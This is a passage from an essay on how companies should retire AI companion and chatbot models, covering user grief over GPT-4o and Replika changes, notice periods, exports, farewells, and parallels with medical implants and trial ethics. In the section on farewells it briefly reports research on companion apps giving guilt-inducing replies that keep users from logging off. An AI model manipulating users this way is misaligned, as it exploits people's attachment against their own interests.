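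Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o for its occasional outstanding replies, because it was less consistent than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it drew no comparable protest. The researchers respond that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that users missed GPT-4o's humour or phrasing and called this empathy. They could feel that loss even if the new model was just as kind.

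### Who is missing from these studies

Social media posts can show that a reaction exists and how people describe it, but not how common it is among ordinary users. The posts in Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one per 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users. They averaged nearly ten posts each. The 1,482 posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts.

The people who post also differ from those who don't, since someone heartbroken by a new model may write about it every day and someone who barely notices it has no reason to. Some researchers also study only the posts that got the most attention. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used the 1,506 top-ranked posts of a forum with more than 27,000 members, because the researchers could obtain no others. It identified coping with model updates and loss as one of six main themes, but such posts may have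 ranked highly because members found them moving.

However, some users who don't post are also hurt. Ruth has told only the assistant about the quarrel with her husband, so she is unlikely to say on a public forum that she misses the assistant. The posts could therefore exaggerate how often an ending hurts people and still leave out some of those it hurts most.

A better estimate would come from surveying a random sample of users before and after a change. The closest study so far is the Elon University survey, which asked people only how they expected to feel. Only the company can randomly sample its own users, and it could do so for every model it retires.

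### Planned or unplanned, announced or not

Kelly and colleagues classify discontinuations by whether the company planned them and whether it warned users:

| | Users had warning | Users had no warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | Guided wind-down, such as a scheduled end date with tapering | Silent discontinuation, such as an update that changes the system's manner |
| **Unplanned** | Emergency closure with brief notice, such as after a security incident | Abrupt loss, such as a sudden insolvency |

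In any of these situations, the service may disappear or keep running with a different personality. Kelly and colleagues call the latter "zombie AI".

Replika's 2023 update belongs in the top right of the table. The Italian order may have come as a surprise, but it gave Luka 20 days to comply and did not require it to change the app outside Italy. Luka could have warned users elsewhere in advance. The app kept running, so the update was also an example of zombie AI.

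The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 belongs in the top left, since OpenAI planned and announced it. But most users lost access 15 days after the announcement, with no tapering. The classification doesn't distinguish two weeks' notice from a year's, so a company could claim the best category after doing very little.

### Notice and closing messages

Kelly and colleagues recommend a minimum notice period but don't specify its length. Chinese law requires notice but also sets no minimum. Doctors who stop treating a patient have to allow enough time for the patient to find someone else, and the same test would work for companies closing a service. A user can save old conversations in an afternoon, but finding a therapist often takes weeks or months. By that standard, two or three months would be reasonable for a planned closure, and OpenAI's 15 days were too few.

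A company replacing a model can also keep the old one available alongside the new one for a while, as Naito and Poonsiriwong et al. both suggest. Ruth could try the new model on a quiet evening and go back to the old one if she had a bad night. A serious security flaw might make this impossible, but the company can still do it when the only reason for the change is a product launch.

If there is no time for a gradual ending, Kelly and colleagues want at least a closing message that explains the reason, accepts that users may be upset and points to other support. The evidence from Reddit suggests adding whether the change is permanent. For Ruth's assistant, the company might write:

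"On 1 May we will replace the model you have been talking to, because we can no longer maintain it safely. We will not bring it back. Your conversations and saved notes will stay in your account, but the replies may sound different. Some people find this upsetting. You can try the new model now, and this page lists places to find someone to talk to."

A company should call a removal permanent only if it intends to keep to that. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it, which was kind to the people who missed it but also gave them good reason to think that enough protest would reverse the next removal. It would have been better to decide before launching GPT-5 how long GPT-4o would stay available.

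### Exporting conversations

Kelly and colleagues recommend letting users download their conversations, along with a short summary of their goals, the skills they have practised and what to do in a crisis. They suggest that the transcripts could comfort people as keepsakes. The summary may be more useful than the transcripts, because few people will search through months of messages for a piece of advice that helped them.

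An export can also keep the cycle of failed repairs going. The user who wrote about the "cyclical sequence of pain" kept an archive and repeatedly loaded it into new systems. This is not a good reason to withhold the files, since they contain the user's own words and other people may want them for different purposes. But the company could tell users that another model can imitate the old one's style from a transcript without behaving the same way.

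Ruth's transcripts would also contain her husband's medical details and an account of the quarrel, so the company should have her download them herself rather than email them to an inbox her sister might be able to open.

### Continued access

The surest way for a company to avoid the harm of an ending is to keep the model available. It could close an old model to new users but keep it open to existing ones, much as Luka did when it restored Replika's earlier features. It could also publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others could run it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This means it could bring a model back later, but users have no access in the meantime.

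Old models can be dangerous, though. In Keeman and Keeman's test, GPT-4o was worse than its successors at noticing a crisis, and the people who most want to keep a model may be the ones who rely on it in a crisis. Publishing the weights would increase the danger because the company could no longer correct the model or add safeguards. Giving existing users a few more months of access seems a fair compromise if the company keeps its crisis detection running alongside the old model.

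Continued access makes little sense when a company ends a service because access is harmful, as with Character.AI's ban for minors. A short taper, such as a daily time limit, is more defensible, but teenagers who have confided in a character also need to know why it is going away and who else they could talk to.

### Users at high risk

For users who are suicidal, severely depressed or recently out of a crisis, Kelly and colleagues propose a longer taper, earlier referral and, where possible, human oversight. They also point out that people in rural or poor areas may have nothing to replace the service with. Vulnerable users are hard to identify, because the company would have to infer their mental state from private conversations and would miss people who had learned not to mention suicide. Giving extra time only to those who seemed desperate would also give users a reason to exaggerate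 their distress.

Letting anyone ask for an extra month without giving a reason would be simpler. Human check-ins could then go to the much smaller group whose messages contain explicit signs of danger. No closure should cut off a conversation in which someone is talking about suicide. The company can keep that chat open past the deadline until the person has reached somebody else.

### Could a scripted farewell make the loss worse?

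Some users want to say goodbye. One person in Lai's study wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." A farewell could mark the loss as final and let the user say what the conversations had meant.

It could also deepen the attachment it is supposed to ease. De Freitas argues that companions that appear distressed appeal to people's urge to look after others as well as their need for comfort. He uses this to explain why guilt-inducing replies keep users from logging off, but it applies at least as well to a shutdown. If the assistant told Ruth that it was frightened or would miss her, she might feel that she was abandoning it, though she could do nothing to save it. A eulogy in the model's own voice, like the one in OpenAI's launch demonstration, also encourages people to see a product change as a death.

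Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed a companion to avoid this. It looks like a cloud so that users expect it to disappear one day. At the end, it tells them that the relationship had "a beginning, a middle, and an end", and that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me". A closing ceremony also states that the companion was not real. The wording still has the companion speak as someone being left behind, and the researchers have not tested whether the design helps.

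The trial by Kirk and colleagues does not settle the question either. The people who said goodbye on the last day had chosen to, probably because they were already more attached, so the farewell may not have caused their greater sadness. A company closing a service could find out by offering the farewell to a randomly chosen group of users.

Until somebody does this, the safest option is for the company to announce the ending in its own name and for the model to respond kindly if a user wants to say goodbye. If Ruth thanks the model for the past few months, it could reply, "I'm glad these conversations helped. What you told your sister, and what you've worked out about the quarrel, doesn't depend on me."

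### When the maker of an implant stops supporting it

The same problem is worse with medical implants, because users cannot quickly switch to another product. The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people limited artificial vision. More than 350 people received one. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. In 2022, IEEE Spectrum reported that one patient did not learn that he would get no upgrade until he called his rehabilitation therapist, whom the company had just laid off.

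Losing an implant can also resemble losing a companion. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her of seizures. She came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the device, but surgeons removed it in 2013.

Since January 2025, the European Union has required makers of medical devices to give at least six months' warning if they expect to stop supplying a device and stopping could cause serious harm. The warning goes to the authorities and to the hospitals, professionals and distributors that the company supplies directly, so patients may have to learn of it from their doctor. The rule concerns the supply of devices and does not oblige a company to repair those already implanted in patients.

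The case for a long period of support is weaker for AI companions than for implants, because a discontinued companion does not leave a dead device behind someone's eye. But an AI company can contact its users directly, which makes notice much easier to give. The stronger lesson is that a bankrupt company cannot honour a promise of six months' support, whether it makes implants or companions. Makers of either could set aside a reserve for the final months, or arrange in advance for another company to take over.

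### What researchers owe participants when a trial ends

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known statement of ethics for medical research. Its 2024 version requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial begins, for participants to keep receiving a treatment after the trial ends if they still need it and the trial finds it beneficial and reasonably safe. The researchers, a health system or a government may provide the treatment. An ethics committee must approve any exception, and participants must be told about the arrangements before they agree to take part.

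This rule suits trials of therapy chatbots. If the chatbot helps and some participants still need it, the researchers should have a plan to keep it available or move those people to other care. But many such products disappear after the trial, as Bell and colleagues found with mental health apps. Kelly and colleagues want consent forms to state how long an AI intervention will last, the risks of losing it and the support that will follow.

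Ruth has not joined a trial, and nobody has shown that her assistant treats grief, so its maker does not have the duty to continue a treatment that works. But it still has the duty to plan for the ending, because people can become attached to a product that does them no measurable good. Before a company sells its first subscription to a companion app, it could decide how much notice it would give of a closure, and tell customers when they sign up.
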